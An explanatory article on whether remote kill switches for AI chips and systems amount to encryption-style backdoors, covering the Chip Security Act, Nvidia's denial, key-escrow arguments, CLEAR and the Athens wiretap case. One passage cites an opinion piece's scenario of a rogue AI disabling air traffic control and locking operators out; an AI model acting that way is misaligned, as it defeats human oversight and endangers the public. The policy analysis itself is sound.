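# Is an AI kill switch a backdoor? The exceptional-access argument applied to remote shutdown

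## What is an AI kill switch, and who compared it with an encryption backdoor?

"AI kill switch" is the popular name for any means of remotely halting an AI system or the computer chips it runs on. "Remote stop capability" is a more exact term, since the switch is rarely physical. It is usually a command sent over a network, or the withdrawal of a permission that the system needs to keep running. Legislators and researchers have proposed such capabilities for two purposes. One is to stop a system that behaves dangerously and that its operators can no longer control. The other is to make advanced chips useless to anyone who obtains them in violation of US export controls, which limit who abroad may buy them.

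Opponents call a kill switch a backdoor, meaning a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, and they expect attackers to find it eventually. Their argument comes from a dispute over encryption. Since the early 1990s, officials have asked for a way to read encrypted messages when the law entitles them to, and cryptographers have answered that nobody knows how to build an entrance that only the authorities can use. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) summarizes that answer in its subtitle, which describes requiring government access to all data and communications as mandating insecurity. A kill switch, however, stops machines and doesn't need to read anything, so the comparison depends on what each kind of key does.

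### Keys, secrecy and availability

Encryption scrambles readable data, called plaintext. A decryption key is a secret, in practice a long number, that turns the scrambled data back into plaintext. If the encryption scheme is sound, no one without the key can read the data in any practical amount of time.

A signing key lets its holder mark a message so that a device can distinguish a genuine instruction from a forged one. The holder uses the key to calculate a signature from the message and attaches it. Signing does not hide the message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which is not secret and which a manufacturer can build into every device it sells. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the message. Phones and graphics chips already check signatures when they install software updates. A remote stop would normally use signatures too, with the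 device halting when it receives a stop command with a valid signature. The key used to sign that command is the stop key. A thief who copies it can halt every device that accepts its commands, but cannot use it to read other people's data, as a thief could with a decryption key.

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data) from availability (the system works when its users need it). A stolen patient file is a failure of confidentiality, and a hospital scanner that will not start is a failure of availability. Encryption alone protects only confidentiality.

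The term "exceptional access" concerns confidentiality. Its usual definition comes from the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which the US National Academies published at the height of the first dispute over encryption policy. The term covers situations in which "an authorized party needs and can obtain the plaintext of encrypted data". The committee chose the word "exceptional" to stress that such a situation is "not one that was included within the intended bounds of the original transaction". It noted that there are several ways to provide exceptional access. In one of them, key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key and hands it to the authorities when the law allows.

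Taken literally, the definition excludes a mechanism that can only halt a machine, because nobody obtains any plaintext. But the remark about the original transaction fits such a mechanism rather well. A company that buys a chip expects to run it, and a third party's power to stop it is not part of that agreement, much as a third party's power to read a letter is not part of the agreement between writer and recipient. People who call a kill switch a backdoor usually have this resemblance in mind.

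### Where a remote stop can sit

Most people use advanced AI as an online service, sending requests to a model on servers that the developer or another operator controls. The operator needs no special hardware to stop the model or cut off one customer. It can end the programs that run the model or cancel the customer's account.

Many operators rent their servers from a cloud provider, which controls the electricity, the network connection and the customer accounts. The provider can therefore halt an AI system without its operator's cooperation. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, some Chinese firms rent computing power in foreign data centres instead of buying the chips, and a bill in Congress would extend export policy to such rentals by letting the US Commerce Department regulate them.

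A stop can also be built into the chip itself, in its circuitry or in its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. The chip might halt on a signed command or fail to start without a valid licence. This kind of stop works wherever the chip goes, including after a resale or theft, and the owner of the building has no control over it.

The remaining place for a kill switch is ordinary software on a customer's own machine, such as a program that contacts its vendor at start-up and closes if the vendor has withdrawn permission. A stop is hardest to enforce here because the customer controls the machine and, with enough skill, can delete the check or feed it a false answer.

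Openly released models have no such place by default. The developer releases the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that, together with a fairly small program, makes up the working system. Anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it and run it on private hardware, without going through an operator or cloud provider. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for regulating hardware because trained models, data and algorithms are easy to share and so inherently difficult to control, whereas chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. The chip is the one place left from which an outsider might still stop a downloaded model on someone's own computer, which partly explains why the dispute over backdoors began with chips.

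### The Chip Security Act

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, included "hardware-based remote enforcement", such as a stop built into the chip, in a list of ways to enforce rules on AI development. They did not all agree on which items were desirable. A year and a half before Nvidia entered the argument, they warned that such mechanisms could cause bad outcomes if poorly designed or implemented. They also wrote that controlling computing power in general could leak strategic and commercial information, threaten privacy and concentrate power, among other risks. Their proposed guardrails included leaving small-scale computing alone and surrounding every control with procedural safeguards.

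In the spring of 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who once designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters that he would introduce a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips. The bill would also have them write rules to prevent chips from booting up without a proper export licence, which is effectively a kill switch.

The bill that reached the U.S. Congress as the *Chip Security Act* (2025) was milder. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga led a companion bill in the House. The Senate text ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require "location verification" on advanced chips for export within 180 days of enactment. It did not require that anyone be able to disable a chip, but it did order a study that touched on the idea. Within a year, the Secretary was to assess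 further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and weigh their potential to introduce new vulnerabilities. If the Secretary judged a mechanism appropriate, the text obliged the Secretary to make it mandatory within two years, with no further vote in Congress. An opponent could therefore fairly say that the bill opened a path to a kill switch, even though it did not require one.

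Location verification checks where a chip is, but doesn't provide a way to halt it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the leading method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Kuala Lumpur.

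### China's summons and Nvidia's post

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in question. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned it over the H20, a chip it had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulators also pointed to the American lawmakers' call for tracking. Their accusation combined tracking with remote disabling, although the bill in Washington required only tracking. The unnamed experts' claim is weak evidence that the H20 had a working kill switch, and Nvidia denied that it had one.

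Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., issued the denial within days, in August. According to Tom's Hardware, the company published it in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* assured Chinese customers that Nvidia's chips contained no hidden controls and urged American policymakers not to require any. It also made the most explicit comparison between a kill switch and an encryption backdoor.

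Reber's central claim is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. He writes that good security rests on "defense in depth", meaning layers of safeguards that prevent any one weakness from compromising or shutting down a whole system. A stop that every chip accepts bypasses those layers, because whoever gains control of it does not have to defeat the other safeguards. He calls it a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and notes that Nvidia's processors run CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic management and self-driving cars. This argument concerns availability and holds even if nobody reads any data, so it applies to a kill switch more directly than the rest of his case. He argues from principle and gives no example of an attacker who gained control of a remote stop.

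Reber cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a key escrow system for its own access. He recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, that the scheme created centralised vulnerabilities, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. But Clipper was meant to let officials read conversations, whereas a stop-only mechanism can halt a system but cannot read, change or direct it. The worries about centralisation and lost confidence therefore apply to such a mechanism more easily than the worry about secrecy. Reber does not separate these worries, and his post repeatedly pairs "kill switches and backdoors".

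He also objects that a kill switch hardwired into a chip would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and he compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nobody can patch circuitry in a chip that has already shipped, whereas vendors can patch software after someone finds a mistake in it. He notes that they did so when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental weaknesses in computer processors. The objection about permanence is strong against a kill switch in the circuitry but much weaker against one in firmware, which the vendor can replace. His objection about user control applies to both.

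Defenders of chip controls had pointed out that millions of people can already locate and wipe a lost phone remotely. Reber replies that "find my phone" and "remote wipe" are optional software features under the user's control. His reply distinguishes hardware from software and control by a third party from control by the owner, and the second distinction matters more. An owner who dislikes the phone feature can turn it off, and an owner who uses it gives nobody else power over the phone. On this reading, Reber objects only to remote stops controlled by someone other than the owner, which is also what the National Research Council's phrase about the original transaction describes.

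In the post, Reber warns of controls that work "without user knowledge and consent" and writes that no "secret backdoor" is a good one. The Chinese regulators alleged secrecy, but the charge fits the American proposals badly. The Chip Security Act would have been a public statute, with an unclassified report to Congress.

Nvidia sells the chips concerned, so it had a clear commercial reason to argue as it did. Fortune observed that any safety concern in Beijing could jeopardise sales of the H20 in China. According to Transformer, Nvidia's real worry was that foreign customers would lose trust in its products, whether because of a backdoor or a tracking rule. This commercial interest is a reason not to treat the post as a neutral expert assessment, especially where it conflates tracking with disabling. It does not make the engineering argument wrong, since cryptographers with nothing to sell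 had made an older version of it for decades.

### The replies, and the bill since then

Huizenga's bill moved away from anything like a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July 2025, before the summons, allowed on-site audits or company certifications instead of the timed signal. By March 2026 the bill had a clause to ensure that required mechanisms would not affect how the chips function, as one of its supporters noted in FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

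In June Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Using Reber's vocabulary, it states that nothing in it may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area). The same clause rules out a mandate for location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also exempts chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which covers at least some of the scanners and radar sets on Reber's list. The amendment no longer requires the Secretary to study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips.

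The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers Nvidia point by point in *The Chip Security Act* and gives three reasons why the comparison with Clipper fails. Clipper needed new cryptographic hardware, whereas location checks can be added through a software update. Clipper was meant for reading private communications, but a location check cannot reveal what a chip computes. Clipper was also a classified government programme with secret algorithms, whereas companies would run the location checks themselves and notify the government only of a diversion. The group also defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access. By that definition, a mechanism in a published law could not easily count as one.

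These are good answers for location checks but much weaker ones for a kill switch. Only the point about reading data would apply to a stop-only mechanism without further conditions. A stop might well need new hardware, and it is useful for export control only if the company holding the chip does not control it. The group does not try to defend a kill switch. It responds to Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware by saying that it does not want them either, and it calls them vulnerabilities. Nvidia and its most direct critic therefore agree that a remote stop in a chip is a security hazard.

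The group slightly overstates the law when it writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the June text, the Act cannot be read as an order to require them, but the text does not make them unlawful, and another line in the same clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Some objectors oppose even location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says these checks would create weaknesses in the systems that the chips power. The Action Fund disagrees, arguing that they would extend identity checks that Nvidia's chips can already perform.

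The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, with minimal changes according to people familiar with the talks. She described the bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia made a concession on tracking that week, announcing that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its own software, which can locate processors for government audits. It had not agreed to kill switches, which the bill no longer required.

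Meanwhile, the dispute had spread from smuggled chips to AI systems that escape control. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (29 July 2026) attacked the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would force technology companies to build in a way to stop their AI systems. It opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of their own servers, and it dismisses the bill as a response to science fiction. The headline extends Reber's point about chips to AI in general by claiming that the safeguard would itself cause the catastrophe.

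Foster, too, has returned to his first idea. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relayed an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. The bill would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If the chip had to repeat the check at intervals, this would be a licence-renewal design, or dead man's switch, in which the chip runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. Such a bill would require what Reber wrote against in 2025, and its supporters could not answer him by saying that it contains no kill switch.

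## What does the "keys under doormats" argument say?

Nvidia's case against kill switches borrows from an argument that largely the same group of cryptographers made in two documents published eighteen years apart. In the 1990s the US government was using export rules to promote "key recovery", its name for key escrow and similar arrangements. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) asked what any system would need to give police quick access to encrypted data without the user's knowledge. They did not judge the merits of particular products.

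Most of the group reconvened in 2015, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages and phones. Comey said he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and rejected the word "backdoor". In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson and colleagues replied that such access would do even more damage than it would have twenty years earlier, because far more of society now depended on encryption.

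In the design that "Keys Under Doormats" considers, software encrypts each message with a fresh session key, then encrypts that key so that only the recipient can recover it. Escrow adds a second encrypted copy of the session key, which an escrow agent can open with its own private key. The software sends both copies with the message. Police who intercept the message take the second copy to the agent, who recovers the session key for them.

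### The premises

Taken together, the two documents rest their case on eight premises.

1. Reserved access creates a path to the data that did not exist before. Engineers can build ordinary encryption with no route to the plaintext except through the users' own keys. Key recovery adds another route, and the users cannot control it.

2. The extra path makes the system more complicated, and complicated systems contain more flaws. Abelson and colleagues observed in 1997 that people still found exploitable flaws in products without key recovery, whose requirements were fairly simple. Most of the key recovery schemes proposed by then had also turned out to have weaknesses, including schemes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which they thought might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world. Publishing a design helps, but slowly. The 2015 paper gives the example of the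 Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, which its inventors published in 1978. Nobody found its security flaw until 1995.

3. Escrow concentrates the reward for an attacker. An agent holds the means to open many customers' data, so breaking into one office may be worth more than breaking into thousands of separate computers. In the simplest design, every session key in the system is recoverable with the agent's one private key. Abelson and colleagues called that key a single point of failure, and noted that several commercial products already worked in almost exactly this way. Each encrypted file would also have to indicate where its recovery information was, which would show a thief where to go.

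4. Some of the people with authorised access will abuse it. An employee might act out of greed or ideology, or under blackmail. Abuse can also become official practice, for example if a national police agency uses its access to help that country's companies.

5. Escrow destroys forward secrecy. In a system with this property, the two ends of a conversation agree on a new key each time and delete it afterwards. Someone who breaks in next year cannot read this year's calls, even with a recording of the scrambled signal, because the keys no longer exist. Key recovery requires the opposite, since police may ask for an old conversation long after it took place. Somebody must therefore preserve a means of recovering its key, and a single theft can expose years of past messages. A related problem is forgery. Many modern systems use one temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody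 has altered it, so an agent who discloses that key also gives away the power to fake messages.

6. Police want to use the access covertly. The owner of a key is the person most likely to notice its misuse and to care about it, and a covert system keeps the owner uninformed. Abelson and colleagues added in 2015 that secrecy makes security testing difficult and less effective.

7. A great many officials would need answers quickly. The 1997 report counted over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and the Commerce Department's rules at the time required recovery agents to respond within two hours, day or night. For each request the agent would have to verify the officer, the court order and the target, recover the right key, send it securely and keep a record. Engineers would normally store so valuable a key offline, or split it among several people so that none of them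 could use it alone. By 2015 the authors considered both precautions impractical if police needed rapid access. In 1997 they had been slightly less categorical about splitting. They accepted that it could reduce the risk, but expected it to at least double the agent's costs and to create a new weak point wherever the parts came together.

8. Countries will make conflicting demands. Abelson and colleagues thought this might be the greatest obstacle of all. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, the Chinese police may demand the same access as the British police. French and German organisations have little reason to buy products that the US government can read when they could buy local ones. Giving each country its own key does not solve the problem either, because travellers carry their phones across borders.

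Much of this list follows from the police's request for fast, secret access to past and present messages on nearly every product in the world. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues traced the difficulties to the government's basic requirements rather than to any particular design. A proposal that gives up some of those requirements might therefore escape some of the objections. Abelson and colleagues doubted that small concessions would be enough. They knew of few, if any, secure systems that worked on such a scale, even with a day to answer each request.

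### What the authors claim

Most of what the two documents assert is weaker and easier to defend than the popular version of the argument, which is that attackers will always get in. The 1997 report concludes that a system with key recovery is "inherently less secure" than one without it, as well as more expensive and harder to use. This can be true even if the risk is small in both systems. Matt Blaze, one of the report's authors, made the same kind of claim to the press. According to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997), he said that the risks of unauthorised disclosure were "much greater" with key recovery than without it.

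Some passages go further. The 1997 paper called it inevitable that a global key recovery system would sometimes release the wrong key or compromise security in other ways. It described a system with thousands of agencies and hundreds of billions of session keys, where an occasional mistake is close to certain. It doesn't follow that one well-guarded key will leak. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015), in a list of questions for lawmakers, asks what would happen "when (not if)" critical secrets such as the private keys came out. This is effectively the slogan, but the paper doesn't estimate how soon it would happen.

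"Keys Under Doormats" places the burden of proof on anyone proposing a mandate. It recommends that they first publish concrete technical requirements, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses and hidden costs, and that legislators reject any proposal that arrives without them. This is a reasonable rule, because critics cannot find the flaw in a system that nobody has specified. The paper does not prove that every possible design is unsafe, and it could not have done so, since the FBI had never described one in enough detail.

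"Keys Under Doormats" compares exceptional access with a rule that ground staff must be able to take control of every aeroplane, to show that something desirable can still be a bad idea. Such control would be useful against a hijacker or a suicidal pilot, but the paper says that nobody takes such proposals seriously because the complexity, cost and risk would be too great. The comparison has nothing to do with secrecy, which suggests that the authors did not think their reasoning applied only to encrypted data.

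### How likely is "sooner or later"?

A short calculation makes the slogan precise. Suppose that several organisations each hold a key that opens the whole system. In any one year, each has the same probability p of suffering a compromise, meaning that an unauthorised party gains use of its key. A holder then gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the holders' fortunes are independent of one another and from year to year. With n holders, the probability that all of them get through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself nT times, so the chance of at least one compromise is

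1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

With p = 1%, five holders and twenty years, the exponent is 100. Since 0.99^100 is about 0.37, the chance of at least one compromise is about 63%. If each holder is ten times more careful, so that p = 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. Other lifetimes give these figures for five holders:

| Annual probability per holder | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 92% |
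| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |

As T grows, (1 − p)^(nT) shrinks towards zero for any constant p above zero, so a compromise becomes certain in the limit. The slogan is correct in that sense, but so it would be for every lock and password, and it is no help in estimating when a compromise will happen. Five holders reach an even chance of a compromise after about 14 years if p is 1%, but after about 139 years if p is 0.1%, which is longer than anyone is likely to keep a particular mechanism in service. The rate of compromise therefore has to be compared with the lifetime of the mechanism, and the product npT is a rough guide. "Sooner or later" is a fair description if npT is near one or above, and misleading if it is far below one.

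The result depends on the holders being compromised independently and on p staying constant. Holders who buy the same equipment may share a flaw. If all five were always compromised together, the twenty-year chance of a compromise would be 18% instead of 63%, the same as for a single holder. The value of p may rise as attackers improve or as the key comes to protect more. It may also fall, and if it falls fast enough, a compromise is no longer certain to happen eventually. For example, if five holders each start at 1% and halve their risk every year, the total chance of a compromise stays below 10% forever.

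The same arithmetic shows how much the demand for speed increases the risk. One holder with p = 1% has an 18% chance of losing the key within twenty years. If two independent holders each keep half of the key and a thief needs both halves, the chance over the same period falls to about 3%. "Keys Under Doormats" argues that police would have to do without this sort of protection if they wanted answers within hours.

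Neither document gives a value for p, so the formula alone cannot settle the dispute. Only the record of real systems can show whether p is closer to 1% or 0.01%.

### The defenders' designs

The most serious replies came in 2018. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) complained that the discussion of lawful access lacked the details that matter in security. Both worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which also advises on protecting information. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, or code-breaking (Israel Defense, *British Intelligence Wants Access to Cloud Information and Encrypted Devices*). The cryptographers had made a similar complaint in 2015, when they asked governments to write down what they wanted.

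The essay belonged to a series on the legal affairs site Lawfare, where Susan Landau, a co-author of the 2015 paper, reviewed the contributions. She found many of the arguments predictable but thought Levy and Robinson's piece was "something different". Another contributor, Varia (2018), in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, separated the question of whether such access is socially desirable from the question of whether anyone can build it. Landau reported his view that politics had distorted the issue and that more technical research might provide a solution, but objected that he had not dealt with the underlying security risk.

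Ray Ozzie, a former chief technical officer of Microsoft, went further and proposed a design for unlocking phones, which he called CLEAR. The journalist Steven Levy described it in a Wired article that Columbia Engineering has reprinted. When a phone is activated, it generates a secret PIN, encrypts it with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. Only the manufacturer has the matching private key, which it keeps in a tamper-proof machine inside a vault. Police who have seized the phone and obtained a court order read the encrypted PIN from the lock screen and send it to the manufacturer. Employees decrypt it in the vault and send back the PIN, which the police use to unlock the phone. A chip inside then permanently disables the phone, which preserves its contents as evidence.

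CLEAR addresses several of the premises. Nobody can use it from a distance, because the encrypted PIN is on the phone. Each PIN opens only one phone, and the manufacturer does not need to store a database of customers' keys. Owners who get their phones back can tell that someone has opened them, because the phones no longer work.

Ozzie's main argument for the vault was that manufacturers already have one. They guard the keys they use to sign operating system updates, and a stolen key could put billions of users at risk. If the public trusts Apple with an update key, he argued, a second key under the same protection adds no weakness that Apple does not already have to manage. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner, found the approach "completely reasonable" and called it ridiculous to think that nobody could engineer secure access.

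Landau replied that a manufacturer rarely uses its signing key but would use an access key often. *Op-ed* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018) expanded on this, arguing that employees would have to use the access key several times a day, because police spoke of thousands of phones they could not open, and that nobody knows how to do that securely. It also argued that an access key is far more valuable than a signing key for most attacks, because a thief could use it immediately on a chosen phone. Ozzie answered that large companies already manage keys at scale, and cited Apple's system for verifying thousands of app developers.

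In terms of the formula, the critics argue that two keys in the same vault do not have the same p. That seems right, because every use of a key is an opportunity for error or fraud. But Ozzie's comparison still weakens the slogan somewhat. The public already accepts a small annual chance of disaster with update keys because the benefit is large, so the existence of a risk is not enough by itself to rule out a second key.

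CLEAR also had a specific flaw, which the cryptographer Eran Tromer pointed out when Ozzie presented the scheme at Columbia University in January 2018. CLEAR's critics later called the attack "phone in the middle". A criminal who wants to open a stolen phone, say that of a defence company's chief executive, prepares a second phone that passes off the stolen phone's encrypted PIN as its own. The criminal then lets the police seize the second phone. The police, acting in good faith, send the encrypted PIN to the manufacturer and enter the decrypted PIN into the second phone, which relays it to the criminal.

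Ozzie conceded the flaw and said he could fix it. Steven Levy wrote that Ozzie had started to change the debate. Steven Bellovin, another co-author of the 2015 paper, had attended the meeting and drew the opposite conclusion in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018). The episode is good evidence for the premise about complexity, because a very experienced engineer had missed a serious weakness in a fairly simple scheme. It is weaker evidence that the problem has no solution. Tromer found the flaw before anyone had built the system, which is what the cryptographers had wanted from public review.

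Three days after the op-ed, the same critics published a longer assessment, *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018). They worked through seven questions that a committee of the US National Academies had written for judging such proposals. They could not answer many of the questions because CLEAR was "a sketch of an idea" without procedures for checking who was requesting access and on what authority. They warned that a thief with the manufacturer's private key would endanger every phone the company had made. Other governments would probably want unlocking centres on their own territory, which would add to the risk. Ozzie had admitted to Steven Levy that the international question was a legitimate concern. A suspect could also defeat the scheme by installing an app that encrypted the data a second time.

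Even so, they thought a version of CLEAR without too great a risk to other people's phones was "possible—though to us, not plausible", and that it would be foolish to legislate on the basis of a sketch. This applies the burden-of-proof argument to a real proposal. It is a good reason not to pass a law yet, but a determined engineer could treat their objections as problems to solve.

Stefan Savage, a computer security researcher who had discussed the problem with Ozzie, published a more cautious design in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone keeps a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that it can write to but not read, and the existing encryption doesn't change. To recover the passcode, investigators must have physical possession of the phone for an extended period. This deliberate delay rules out a quick search while the owner is in another room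 and makes mass surveillance impractical, because an agency would have to seize every phone and hold on to it.

Such a waiting period gives up the rapid response that police had demanded in the 1990s. It also shows a limit of the formula, which includes the number of compromises but not the harm they do. Under the escrow schemes of 1997, someone with a recovery agent's key could read large numbers of intercepted messages at once. An attacker who had defeated the other protections in Savage's design would still have to steal phones one by one and keep each of them for a while. In return, the design gives investigators much narrower access. Like CLEAR, it doesn't cover messages in transit, which were a central part of what governments wanted in 1997.

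A working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, sought middle ground in this debate. Its *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways* dismisses as straw men both the view that everyone should stop looking for ways to enable access and the view that police cannot protect the public without access to all encrypted data. The group did not expect one approach to suit every technology, and it proposed core principles for judging access to mobile phones.

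### The dispute in 2026

In *Security Is Not Enough* (2026), Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, describes "lawful-surveillance protocols" as an active field of cryptography that aims to give governments exceptional access without weakening the security of the whole system. Monteiro argues that people who defend encryption only on grounds of security have little to say about such protocols, whether or not the research succeeds. Even a secure protocol would let governments read private messages, so anyone who objects to that needs an argument about privacy as well as one about stolen keys.

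## Have attackers reached access that was reserved for authorities?

In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used a phone company's police wiretapping function to listen to the prime minister's calls. Foreign hackers have also reached records of official surveillance at Google and at American phone carriers. But the cases critics of exceptional access usually cite differ a good deal. In one, nobody broke in, and in most of the others the intruders seem to have entered through an ordinary weakness and found the reserved access once inside.

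### Clipper, where users could escape the government

Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip as a precedent, though that case involved no break-in. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalled finding its flaw in 1994 while working at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. At the start of an encrypted call, each chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which held the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with a key unique to that chip. Two escrow agencies each kept half of the chip's key, so officers who had intercepted a call needed both halves to recover the session key and listen.

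The scheme depended on users sending the block, so a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. The chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted session key because it lacked the other chip's secrets. It relied instead on a checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key. The checksum was 16 bits long, which allows only 65,536 values. Using a card that the NSA had given him, Blaze found that about that many guesses would produce a false block that the receiving chip accepted. Police who intercepted a call with a false block would recover nothing useful from the block, and the NSA's strong encryption would still protect the call.

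Two people who both altered their devices could obviously avoid escrow. In *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, a summary posted as smb (1994), Blaze's colleague Steven Bellovin called this the less interesting possibility. The more serious one was that a person with an altered device could avoid escrow even when calling someone with an ordinary one.

This flaw, which made the front page of the New York Times, undermined police access but would not have helped a hacker spy on anyone. Blaze describes no theft of escrowed keys and no outsider who listened to a Clipper call. Nvidia's post is right that the design was flawed. Clipper is good evidence that a complicated access mechanism may fail to do its job, but it does little to show that attackers will get in.

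Blaze thought the government's growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target. Clipper was used too little to test this well. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the scheme, and the government had promised to buy a significant quantity of the devices itself. No theft from the database was reported, but it protected so few conversations that this is weak evidence that a database protecting millions would be safe.

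### Athens, where intruders used the wiretaps

The Greek case is the clearest example of outsiders using access meant for the authorities. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Vodafone Greece connected its customers' calls through switches, which were large specialised computers made by Ericsson. Mobile phones encrypted calls only as far as the nearest base station, so they passed through the switches unencrypted. Each switch contained a wiretapping component that could copy a call and send the copy to a police line.

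Ericsson also sold a separate program for managing wiretaps, where the phone company's staff entered each court order. An auditor could compare those orders with the taps running on the switch to find any tap that no court had authorised. Vodafone had not bought this program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the wiretapping component, so the company could tap calls but lacked the usual means of auditing the taps.

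In August 2004, shortly before the Olympic Games in Athens, somebody planted software equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code on three of Vodafone's switches. It operated the wiretapping component directly, kept its list of targets in a concealed part of the memory and hid itself from maintenance staff. It copied the calls of about 100 people to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

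The taps ran for seven months, from August 2004 to March 2005, according to the chronology that Prevelakis and Spinellis published. (Abelson and colleagues gave the figure as ten months in 2015.) In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the hidden software in early March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed at once, which almost certainly warned the intruders. The company later wiped access logs and destroyed visitor books that might have identified them. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody knew who the intruders were, whether they had help from an insider, or how many calls they had heard.

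The intruders somehow gained enough control of the switches to change the software, without stealing a decryption key or forging a warrant. They then used the wiretapping component because it already did what they wanted. They could perhaps have written their own program for copying calls, but that would have been more work and harder to hide. The case strongly supports the cryptographers' premise that reserved access creates a new path to the data. It also shows that a company can have such a path without having asked for it.

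Spinellis noted on his website that Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. Bellovin agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedure, both of which Vodafone had badly neglected. Defenders of lawful access can use this to argue that better procedures might have ended the taps much sooner. But intruders who could hide their software from the switch's own listings might have deceived an auditor as well.

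### Google and Salt Typhoon, where intruders went after surveillance records

Chinese hackers broke into Google in December 2009. When Google disclosed the breach a few weeks later, it mentioned only intellectual property and the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. In May 2013, the Washington Post reported that the hackers had also reached a database about people under US surveillance, according to *Chinese hackers who breached Google reportedly targeted classified data* (l33tdawg, 2013). The Japan Times carried the story as *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013), citing current and former officials who said the database held years of information, including court orders authorising surveillance of Gmail users. The hackers apparently wanted to know which Chinese agents American investigators were watching. It was unclear how much they had learned.

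The attackers reached a record of authorised access, not the access itself. Knowing whom a court has allowed the FBI to watch is very useful to a foreign intelligence service, but it does not let the service read anyone's email. Soon after the breach, Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote both of the cryptographers' papers, made the stronger claim in an essay that the hackers got in by exploiting a system Google had built to comply with search warrants. A reader commenting on his later post, *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (Schneier, 2010), pointed out that he was by then calling this a "rumor". The officials' account in 2013 did not confirm it. The breach is thus weak evidence that attackers take over exceptional access. It is better evidence for the narrower point that authorised surveillance produces a list of targets, which the targets' powerful allies want to read.

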